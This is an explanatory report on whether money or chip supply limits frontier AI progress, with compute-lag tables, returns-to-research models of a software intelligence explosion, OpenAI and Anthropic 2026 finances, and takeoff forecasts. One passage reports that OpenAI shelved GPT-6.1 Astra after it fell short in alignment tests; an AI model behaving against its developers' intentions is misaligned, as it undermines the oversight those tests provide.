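# Whether funding limits slow AI before or during a software-driven intelligence explosion

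## What it means for funding to limit AI progress

Frontier AI laboratories, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The main resource they use is compute, the computing work that AI chips can do. The capacity of a whole fleet of chips is usually measured by the electric power it draws. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to company figures in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the chips, money and data behind AI.

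A laboratory has four main uses for its chips. A final training run produces a model meant for use. Researchers use experiment compute before such a run to test ideas for better algorithms, data and training methods. Serving customers means running finished models for paying users and other outsiders. Internal inference means running models inside the laboratory, including AI agents that do research. All four uses draw on the same chips, and how a laboratory divides them matters a good deal.

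One view is that funding limits AI progress until AI research is automated, then largely stops mattering. AI research is automated when AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers and engineers. Before that point, each new generation of models needs a larger training run on chips that somebody has to finance, so investors, lenders and customers set the pace. Afterward, AI could keep making progress by developing better algorithms for existing chips, with little new money. This second phase is called a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software, without any need for more hardware.

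A funding limit here means a shortage of money that leaves a laboratory with less compute than it wants. Almost every laboratory has one, but the limit binds only when loosening it a little would speed progress. Suppose a laboratory wants 100,000 more chips and can afford to rent 80,000. If cloud companies have 120,000 free, another million dollars would bring more chips and faster work, so the funding limit binds. If they have only 60,000 free, another million dollars would bring no more chips, though it might raise the price. The laboratory still can't afford everything it wants, but chip supply holds it back. If its researchers had no experiments worth running on extra chips, neither money nor chip supply would bind.

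"Capital" can also mean three things: the upfront money to build new chips and data centres, the monthly money to keep rented chips running, and the revenue a laboratory gives up when it moves chips from customers to research. The view that funding stops mattering is most plausible for the first, because that money turns into compute slowly.

### Stock, flow and lag

The installed stock is the set of chips already running and available to a laboratory, whether owned or rented. Spending is a flow that adds to the stock each year. If spending stops, the stock stops growing, but the existing chips remain.

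Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. In Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimate that the flow, measured as quarterly additions, has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. When compute grows this fast, most of any company's fleet is new. OpenAI, for example, had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, of which 1.3 had arrived that year.

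There is a long wait between deciding to spend money on computing power and being able to use it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that building or reserving data centres takes a year or two. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, needs $32 billion and about two years of construction. Across the sites covered in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the time from breaking ground to one gigawatt of power ranges from 1 to 3.6 years, though the one-year figure is a projection by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Abilene is part of Stargate, a $500 billion programme. Stargate had 0.6 gigawatts running in April 2026, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projects that it will pass 9 gigawatts only by 2029. Chips add a shorter delay of a few weeks to a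 few months between sale and operation.

Lenders also provide money in stages. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a $34.5 billion loan to buy Google-designed chips for Anthropic's use. The lenders committed the whole sum at the outset but release it in about sixteen installments over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives.

Because of the wait, a company buying compute is betting on revenue it does not yet have. In a round-number example Amodei gave Patel, a company has $10 billion of annual revenue at the start of 2026 and expects it to grow tenfold a year, reaching $1 trillion at the end of 2027. The company could order $1 trillion a year of compute to begin then, but if revenue came in at $800 billion, "no hedge on earth" would save it from bankruptcy. It therefore orders less than its forecast would justify. Before AI research is automated,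 much of the funding limit comes from companies ordering cautiously, one or two years ahead, even though they believe they could use more compute.

The table below shows how much a laboratory whose chip fleet triples every year would lose if it could no longer add chips. The fleet's present size is set to 1. The middle column shows a milder case, in which the laboratory keeps adding as many chips each year as it added last year, but no more.

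| Time from now | Fleet keeps tripling yearly | Fleet repeats last year's additions | All additions stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 1 year | 3 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 2 years | 9 | 2.3 | 1 |

How much funding matters depends on how long the important part of the explosion lasts. If a laboratory's fleet would otherwise have tripled each year, then with no new money it has about 58 per cent of the chips it would have had after six months, and a ninth after two years. Flat spending does much less harm than a full stop, and somewhat less than the table implies, because AI chips have historically become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. Epoch AI makes the general point that flat spending can still enlarge the stock of chips for years.

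The lag also reduces the early effect of a funding limit, because chips ordered before the money ran out keep arriving. If existing orders cover a full year of growth, the fleet grows as before for that year and then stops. After two years it is a third of the size it would otherwise have reached, rather than a ninth. Even if a laboratory suddenly has plenty of money, new construction that it finances on the first day of a six-month explosion will deliver nothing before the explosion ends, so a limit on funding for new construction cannot slow progress during those six months.

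Existing chips, however, can change hands. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which was already built, and part of a second site. A laboratory with enough money could make more such deals during an explosion, if the owners preferred the rent to keeping the chips for themselves. These deals would raise the laboratory's share of the world's compute without changing the total, so funding would still limit that laboratory's progress.

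OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so they have to keep paying to use it. Amodei put the cost of a gigawatt at roughly $10–15 billion a year. At that rate, a fleet of 1.9 gigawatts costs between $19 billion and $28 billion a year, or about $2 billion a month, even if it doesn't grow. The frozen fleet in the table therefore stays the same size only if someone keeps paying the rent. If a laboratory lost its investors and could not cover the rent from sales, its fleet would shrink. Anthropic's five-year lease on the Google-designed chips secures the chips but also commits the company to the payments. Amodei said the need for revenue also keeps laboratories from putting all their chips into training, because without revenue they could not raise money or buy the next year's compute.

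### How progress could continue on the same chips

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Good did not distinguish between better programs and better hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) splits his loop into three and compares their delays. In the software loop, AI writes better AI software, and the main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, and manufacturers need many months to produce them in quantity (roughly twelve to match the existing stock, by the paper's estimate). In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, each of which takes years. Software goes first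 because its loop can repeat several times before a new stock of chips exists.

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) asks what follows if software, rather than hardware, is what limits AI. It takes up an argument then common among forecasters that computers would soon match the brain cheaply, that the right software would follow within two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore arrive before 2060. Sandberg set out their reply in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will run on the largest machine its makers can afford, with little capacity left for extra copies, and the explosion can go only as fast as hardware grows. If software is the obstacle, hardware will keep improving until the missing ideas are found. There will then be a "hardware overhang", enough spare computing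 power to run many copies at once, and the explosion can be sudden.

In the hardware-limited case, funding still matters after AI can do research. Modern AI takes vastly more compute to train than to run, which creates an overhang that Sandberg's summary did not consider, even though today's laboratories seem hardware-limited because they buy about as much compute as they dare. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Davidson and Houlden give an illustrative example. They suppose that training an AI able to automate AI research takes 10,000 times the computation of a human lifetime of learning, and that the trained AI needs about as much compute as a human brain to do the same work. If a lifetime of learning means thirty years, the chips that finish such a training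 run in three months could then run about 1.2 million copies at human speed. A laboratory that spent all its money on the training run would therefore still own or rent enough chips to run a very large staff of AI researchers.

Eth and Davidson (2025) analyse what that staff could achieve without more chips, and Davidson and Houlden summarise and extend their argument. Suppose AI software becomes twice as efficient. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers, or an equivalent number of faster or more capable ones, so research effort per month doubles. The next improvement will probably be harder to find. Whether it still comes sooner depends on the returns to research, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If r is 1, effort grows as fast as the difficulty, so each doubling of efficiency takes as long as the last. If r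 is above 1, effort grows faster than difficulty and progress accelerates on fixed hardware. If r is below 1, progress continues but slows.

Davidson and Houlden turn this into a rule for the time T that each doubling takes:

T(next doubling) = T(this doubling) × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

p measures how much research speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. It is estimated at about 0.3, well below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and because experiments need chips as well as people. With r at 1.2, the central estimate, each doubling takes about 3 per cent less time than the one before. With r at 2.4 it takes 11 per cent less, and with r at 0.6 it takes 15 per cent more.

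The evidence for r comes from the history of human AI research. Researchers can compare the growth of the research workforce with the fall in the compute needed to reach a given performance. Davidson and colleagues report that Epoch AI's estimates range from 0.8 to 3.5 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research input, depending on the area of AI. The best data are for computer vision, where the figure is about 1.4.

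Davidson and Houlden double that 1.4 to 2.8, because more efficient training also yields more capable models, and raise it to about 4 for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting. They then reduce it to 3, since experiment compute would no longer be growing, and to 1.7, since past researchers kept finding easy gains each time larger hardware became available and a fixed fleet would offer no such gains. These two reductions for fixed hardware take r from 4 to 1.7, so even on this favourable account a halt in chip growth removes more than half the returns to research. A last cut, to 1.2, allows for returns that worsen as software improves. This final estimate is only just above the threshold, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance of acceleration at about 60 per cent.

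Their forecast of the whole explosion depends less on acceleration than the word "explosion" suggests. They define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in research labour. They guess that this would immediately make software progress between 2 and 32 times faster, with 8 as the middle value. In their accounting, software has supplied half of recent AI progress and growing compute the other half, so an eightfold speed-up in software alone gives about four times the recent overall pace. At r = 1.2, this initial jump contributes more to the forecast than the later acceleration does.

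With compute held fixed, they estimate a chance of about 60 per cent that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would fit into less than one year, and about 20 per cent that more than ten years would. They put the chance of three years of progress within four months at about 40 per cent. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and do not put much faith in the specific numbers. Several of the assumptions favour faster progress, including that no one pauses for safety or legal reasons and that the research fleet never shrinks, which means that a laboratory renting its chips keeps paying the rent. The assumption of no new chips favours slower progress, as they point out, because compute would probably still be growing.

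If new money stopped at the start of a four-month explosion, a chip fleet that had been tripling yearly would end up only about 1.4 times smaller than if it had kept growing. In a one-year explosion, it would end up about three times smaller. The middle values in Davidson and Houlden's equations suggest how much a smaller fleet would slow research. If fewer chips meant only fewer experiments, six months without new money would leave the fleet 1.7 times too small and slow software progress by about 15 per cent at any given level of software. Two years without it would leave the fleet nine times too small and halve the pace. But fewer chips also mean fewer AI researchers. With both effects counted, the slowdown would be about 28 per cent after six months, a nuisance, and about 73 per cent after two years, a severe handicap.

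The translation assumes that extra research labour can keep substituting for scarce experiment compute at a constant rate. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* counts the opposing view among the strongest objections to the idea of a software intelligence explosion. On that view, progress needs large experiments and eventually cannot speed up without more chips.

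## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: is money or chip supply the limit?

OpenAI and Anthropic added chips at about the same pace in 2026, but their finances diverged. By December, Anthropic had raised more money than it could quickly turn into compute, while OpenAI was struggling to close a funding round that would cover about five months of its cash burn.

### OpenAI's losses and its unfinished round

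OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, takes these figures from audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. The net loss was $60.4 billion, but most of the difference between the operating and net losses is a non-cash charge that a company must record on its investors' convertible securities when its value rises. About half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute and one of its investors.

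OpenAI's revenue grew from $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third, but its adjusted operating loss also rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Other reports put the third-quarter loss at $13.5 billion because they include $2.6 billion of pay in shares, which the adjusted figure leaves out (金融界, 2026, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, an article on a Chinese financial news site). Neither figure measures cash. The best guide to cash use is OpenAI's own expectation that it will burn $45 billion in 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*).

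OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing. Its annualized revenue, a projection of a year's sales from recent subscriptions and usage, was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November. That was nearly 20 per cent below the company's target. People at the company told the Wall Street Journal that customers had not increased their spending (reported in Landymore 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

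Investors had already become wary. In September OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it later cut the target to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December the company had secured about $11 billion and had given investors more time to commit. Investors complained that OpenAI was spending too fast and that its accounts were opaque. In September it had also told them to expect annualized revenue nearly $20 billion lower than the figure it had given a month before. Some of the reluctance came from a general fall in AI shares. But *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) notes that since ChatGPT came out, the company had usually raised more than it sought.

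The missing $9 billion is about ten weeks of OpenAI's expected cash burn, so the shortfall alone would not force the company to give up chips. But the shortfall may already have affected what OpenAI works on. In a memo in early December, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff to weigh a project's effect on revenue before starting it, and to plan six months ahead rather than two years. He gave the planned 2027 share listing as the reason, so the memo is only weak evidence of a shortage of money.

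### Anthropic's cash and its commitments

Anthropic's accounts became public on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file with American regulators before selling shares to the public. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, fourteen times that of a year earlier. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion, a little under four times as much as a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports an operating loss of $693 million. Of the $80.7 billion net loss, $72.4 billion came from the same kind of revaluation that increased OpenAI's net loss.

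Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand. On those figures, it had used up about $10 billion of its investors' money, less than a quarter of what OpenAI expected to burn in 2026.

Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter, losing $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. In an amended filing, it attributed the loss mainly to a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations and to $5 billion of compute under short-term contracts. Such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under long-term contracts, according to the filing as quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Excluding the donation charge and share-based pay, the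 operating margin fell from 19 to 15 per cent. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and an unused credit line at the end of September, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

Anthropic then sold shares to the public at $83 each, above the range it had proposed. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), although early expectations had been closer to $2 trillion. The sale came to $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Press accounts often give a figure of $81 billion, which leaves out 147 million extra shares that the underwriting banks exercised an option to buy. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and TSMC (Anthropic, 2026).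 Together, these companies design, make or rent out much of the world's AI hardware.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | −109% | 15% |
| Money from new shares, autumn 2026 | about $11 billion, of $20 billion sought | about $118 billion |

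The revenue rows somewhat overstate Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts all the sales that cloud companies make of its models, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partners' sales.

Anthropic has promised to spend most of this money, and much more. Published totals for its commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, largely because the October filing left the total blank and readers had to add it up themselves. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counts $417 billion for deals that start in 2026 and 2027 and $125–150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031, for a total of $542–567 billion. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. He may be including two other items that Forlini describes, which are deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion and $125.2 billion of rent for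 data centres that partners will run for Anthropic alone. Adding both to Forlini's total gives about $790–810 billion, though some of the SpaceX money may already be in the $417 billion.

The November amendment officially put Anthropic's commitments at $895.4 billion. This covers purchase agreements and leases, including some that Anthropic signed after September and some that have not yet begun. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), about $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, and nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. About $213.8 billion of the total can still be canceled or depends on conditions that have not yet been met. The total excludes another $150–175 billion of likely payments under contracts that fix no dollar amount,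 which would bring it above $1 trillion.

Some of the contracts require Anthropic to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. The $447.5 billion is about $105 billion a year until 2030, while annualized third-quarter revenue was about $68 billion. Anthropic can cover the next year or two from savings, but it needs several more years of growth to pay for the whole plan.

### What a megawatt earns

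The size of the two companies' chip fleets explains why money stopped being Anthropic's main problem. Anthropic began 2026 with slightly less compute than OpenAI, which had roughly 2 gigawatts. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expected both to end the year above 5 gigawatts, according to *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an August 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (no relation). Together they were taking about 30 per cent of the world's new AI compute.

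Dylan Patel puts rent at $10–15 million a year per megawatt, which agrees with Amodei's figure. Anthropic has brought in as much as $50 million a year per megawatt. But when OpenAI served the older GPT-4 on an earlier generation of Nvidia chips, the revenue did not cover the cost.

Suppose a megawatt of computing capacity rents for $12 million a year and brings in $50 million a year in revenue. A laboratory that uses it to serve customers earns back the year's rent in about three months. When serving a model lost money, each extra megawatt needed an investor to cover the loss. Once revenue is four times the rent, the laboratory can pay for more chips from its sales or borrow against them, and it should want every available megawatt at any price below $50 million. Funding then limits the laboratory less, until chip supply becomes the limit and rents rise.

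Prices have begun to move that way. SpaceX had finished chips with no long-term tenant, and Dylan Patel said it was able to charge Anthropic and Google $25–40 million a megawatt, enough to recover its whole investment in about a year. Most compute still rents for much less, and he expected it to stay under $20 million a megawatt even at the end of 2027. Those prices are lower because an ordinary cloud company needs a signed customer contract before it can borrow, so it agrees on the price long before the chips are running. Only companies rich enough to build without a customer, such as SpaceX and Meta, can wait and sell to the highest bidder.

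The $50 million figure seems to describe only the chips that serve customers, not the whole fleet. If each company's fleet averaged about 3.7 gigawatts in the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was about $18 million a year per megawatt and OpenAI's was about $11 million. Dylan Patel estimated that about 40 per cent of a laboratory's compute serves customers. On that basis, each megawatt serving customers earned about $46 million a year at Anthropic, close to his $50 million figure, and about $27 million at OpenAI. These are rough estimates, because outsiders don't know the exact size of the fleets and the two companies count revenue differently.

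The averages for the whole fleet are a better guide to which company needs investors. Anthropic's $18 million covers a normal rent and leaves some for salaries and growth, but OpenAI's $11 million barely covers the rent. So Anthropic's sales can pay for a good part of its expansion, while investors still have to pay for OpenAI's. Dylan Patel thought in August that OpenAI might turn a profit during the third quarter, but it lost $13.5 billion.

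The next megawatt may also earn less than the average one. OpenAI's fleet was presumably still growing in October and November, when its annualized revenue was flat. If a chip shortage had been limiting sales, the new chips should have raised them, unless OpenAI gave them all to research. It seems more likely that OpenAI was short of customers willing to spend more, in which case another megawatt would have earned much less than $27 million.

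### Would another $10 billion bring more chips?

Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term compute in 2026 is fairly direct evidence that chip supply, rather than money, was its limit. It had well over $100 billion available and still paid a premium for chips it could use immediately. A company short of money would more likely have waited for cheaper capacity. At Dylan Patel's prices for scarce chips, $5 billion a quarter rents 500 to 800 megawatts, compared with 1,300 to 2,000 megawatts at ordinary long-term prices.

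Another $10 billion at the scarce price would rent 250 to 400 megawatts for a year, about 5 to 8 per cent of a 5-gigawatt fleet. If OpenAI and Anthropic each had an extra $10 billion, they would bid for the same finished chips, and much of the money would go to higher rent. A lab can also lose chips it rents. According to Cape Fear Advisors, either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their Colossus contract on ninety days' notice. SpaceX could therefore take the chips back if it found a better use for them, which it might well do during an intelligence explosion.

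For OpenAI, $10 billion is less than three months of cash burn. It would help keep rented chips running and staff paid, but might add few chips or none. The troubled funding round is very unlikely to have reduced the number of chips OpenAI had in 2026, because those chips were ordered earlier. If the round does damage, it will show in 2028, when OpenAI will lack data centres it could not afford to reserve in 2026 or 2027.

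With long contracts, money does create supply, after the usual delay, because a signed contract lets a builder borrow to install new chips. At $10–15 million per megawatt per year, $10 billion pays for 130 to 200 megawatts for five years. Anthropic's 2026 shortage was therefore partly a result of the cautious ordering that Amodei described. Its third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier, and no prudent company would have ordered enough compute in 2024 or 2025 to serve that much demand.

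A laboratory's weak finances also hurt the companies that build for it. Lenders to a data centre depend on the tenant to pay the rent, so doubts about OpenAI's revenue make it harder for the companies that own its data centres to borrow. Anthropic's suppliers have responded by providing financing themselves. Forlini lists up to $42 billion of potential financing from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon, on top of the $26 billion that chip and cloud companies later paid for Anthropic's shares. This financing puts more money into new chips, but the suppliers could lose money if Anthropic's sales disappoint.

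### Why the chip industry expands slowly

If a megawatt of AI chips can earn several times its rent, companies should be rushing to build more chip factories. In the August interview, Dwarkesh Patel estimated that a $6 billion investment would let a factory make a gigawatt of AI chips every year. Over five years, the factory would make five gigawatts of chips. The first year's chips would run for five years, the second year's for four, and so on, for a total of fifteen gigawatt-years of use. At $50 million per megawatt per year, that is $750 billion of revenue. Data centres, power and research would take a large part of it, but the return on the factory would still be very large.

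Such a factory depends on a long chain of suppliers. Printing the finest circuits requires extreme ultraviolet light machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, and these need mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss. Dylan Patel expected ASML to make about 100 of the machines in 2030. He agreed that giving Zeiss $10 billion would raise that number if someone also funded every other company in the chain. But he did not expect this to happen in 2026, 2027 or 2028, "because the world is capital constrained". The whole industry would need about $2 trillion in investment in 2027, while the laboratories would earn only hundreds of billions.

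That explains well why OpenAI and Anthropic cannot pay for the entire build-out from their sales. It explains the missing $10 billion for mirrors less well, since Anthropic alone had thirteen times that sum on hand. Dylan Patel's other explanation, that suppliers far up the chain are slow to learn of demand, seems better here. Earlier in 2026, people at Zeiss did not think they would need to make mirrors for even 100 machines a year. If a mirror-maker doubles its plant and demand then falls, it is left with capacity it doesn't need, much as Anthropic would be left with its leases. A customer could remove some of that risk by paying in advance, so money would help, but only if someone committed it years before the chips were due.

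Large cloud companies have so far filled much of the gap between the laboratories' revenue and the cost of building. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) lists their planned spending for the year: about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The total is about $740 billion, up from roughly $410 billion in 2025. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that the spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they invest more cash than their businesses bring in. Both can borrow heavily, but they cannot keep doubling their spending out of profits.

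Smaller builders are more vulnerable to a loss of funding. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, three companies that rent out AI chips, fell by more than 30 per cent in October as investors compared spending on AI with the revenue it produced. These companies have little outside this business to borrow against. If their lenders lend less, laboratories will have fewer new chips to rent in 2027 and 2028, however much cash the laboratories hold. Builders also face political limits. Dylan Patel pointed to efforts in New York, Texas and Ohio to restrict new data centres or make them more expensive, and more money from investors would not end those efforts.

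### Has lack of money delayed a model?

Safety concerns, rather than money or chip supply, caused the best-known delay of 2026. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes that account to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety. In August, Dylan Patel had blamed safety concerns and regulation for three other delays. He said OpenAI had stopped training for two weeks and was holding back an earlier Astra model, and that Anthropic was holding back a successor to its Mythos model.

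A shortage of money might weaken a laboratory's next model without delaying it. Final training runs use only a small part of a large fleet of chips, so a laboratory under financial pressure would probably cut experiments before it cut the final run. Outsiders would then have trouble telling whether money was the reason the model was weaker.

However, delaying a release for safety can leave a laboratory short of money. Dylan Patel argued that when a laboratory withholds its best model, rivals catch up, its revenue per megawatt stops rising, and it can no longer outbid others for chips. OpenAI's flat revenue in autumn fits that pattern. The absence of GPT-6.1 might explain October's figures. Insiders largely blamed the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2, but that model did not come out until November.

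## Forecasts in which spending slows before research is automated

If OpenAI's trouble raising money in 2026 leaves it with fewer chips, the shortage will affect it around 2028. The effect on an intelligence explosion depends on whether AI systems can do AI research by then.

Suppose automating AI research would take three more years at the present pace, and slower growth in compute would halve that pace. If the slowdown starts after one year, the remaining two years of work take four, and automation arrives two years late. If it starts after two and a half years, automation arrives six months late. If it starts after three years, it causes no delay, and the explosion begins with all the chips bought during three years of fast spending. The slowdown then matters only if the explosion lasts long enough for the shortfall in new chips to affect it.

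### A forecast in which progress depends on compute alone

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, project that a slowdown in compute growth around 2028 would delay AI progress by several years. They measure progress by time horizon, a statistic from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. This horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while the compute used for research and training also grew exponentially.

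In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A. Algorithms improve according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is experiment compute, λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Researchers do not appear in the equation. After a while, algorithmic efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. If training and experiment compute also grow together, everything that lengthens the horizon grows in proportion to total research compute:

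growth rate of horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

where c is a constant estimated from past data. Halving compute growth therefore halves horizon growth. The equation rules out a software intelligence explosion, because no number of AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the model only for the period before such an explosion starts.

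They tested part of the model on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families that each come in several sizes with nearly the same algorithms. In both, the horizon rose roughly as a fixed power of training compute, with some levelling off among the largest models. This supports the link between compute and horizon, but it is not evidence about whether experiment compute alone drives better algorithms.

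They use OpenAI's own spending forecast, which The Information reported in September 2025. Spending growth stays near the earlier trend until about 2028 and then slows, and they assume that the 2029–2030 growth rate continues afterward. Under this forecast, a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, it arrives seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require is still to be made when the slowdown starts. If the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are longer, and even a one-week horizon at 50 per cent reliability is delayed by seven years rather than two.

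Whitfill and colleagues also tried adding human researchers to their model, giving labour two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic research. Halving compute growth then cut horizon growth by 45 per cent instead of 50. The difference is small because they assumed that labour grows only as fast as OpenAI's staff, about 1.6-fold a year. On their estimates, research labour would have to grow fivefold a year to offset a fall in compute growth from threefold a year to 1.7-fold. No company can hire that fast, but AI agents might add labour at that rate. The long delays therefore depend on AI doing little of the research before spending slows.

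### Investment in three takeoff models

In an older model, investors respond to automation. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, simulated the period between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of the world's cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Investors "wake up" when AI can automate 6 per cent of those tasks. After that, the largest training run's share of the world's AI computing grows about threefold a year until it reaches a cap. World spending on chips doubles about every three years, and spending on a single run can rise to about 1 per cent of world GDP.

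Once the share reaches its cap, progress slows. Davidson estimated that effective compute in the largest run, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would grow about fivefold a year while the share was rising and 2.5-fold afterward. His best guess was that full automation needed 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20 per cent automation. Leaving out any help from AI, that increase takes about eight years if a rising share supplies a factor of ten, and about ten years if the share has already peaked. In 2023 he thought the share could still grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but that by 2030 only a factor of 10 to 100 would remain. Progress would therefore be faster after early automation than after late automation, because investors would have more room to increase spending. In *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, extra investment likewise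 makes the explosion faster only if investment has not peaked before the explosion starts.

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, the AI Futures Project, instead sets compute growth in advance, so investors in the model do not react to automation. Compute growth slows as chips, investment and energy run short. The model projects slower growth in compute and research staff than the group's earlier model did, and these two changes together delayed the forecast of a superhuman coder by about a year.

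In this model, spending can still matter after automation. In some simulations the explosion fizzles, and AI reaches superintelligence only after compute has grown further. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in less than three years at 60 per cent. In the other 40 per cent of cases, a slowdown that began after automation would have time to seriously slow progress.

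METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) models a similar path. Its author, Thomas Kwa, assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Growth then drops to twofold in 2030 and falls gradually to 1.25-fold by 2058, which is close to the AI Futures path. The median date for automating 99 per cent of AI research is late 2032, after the slowdown begins. By then a company has less than half the compute it would have had if growth had stayed at 2.6-fold.

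Automation still arrives in the early 2030s because partial automation makes up for some of the missing chips. When AI does 90 per cent of research tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining tenth, so human effort on each of those tasks rises tenfold. Changing the relative importance of labour and compute barely moves Kwa's date, although he did not vary the projected growth in compute. The date depends more on how quickly ideas become harder to find and how much better AI must become to automate the next group of tasks. Kwa expects superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless someone deliberately slows progress, or unless growth in compute and staff slows around 2030 and laboratories also find no new way to improve their models.

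Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the world economy, goes furthest in the other direction. In the model, a planner with perfect foresight divides the world's output between consumption and investment. Because the planner already knows what automation will be worth, it invests in advance, without waiting for evidence that automation will pay off. Spending is slowed mainly by an adjustment cost, which makes chips more expensive the faster the world adds them.

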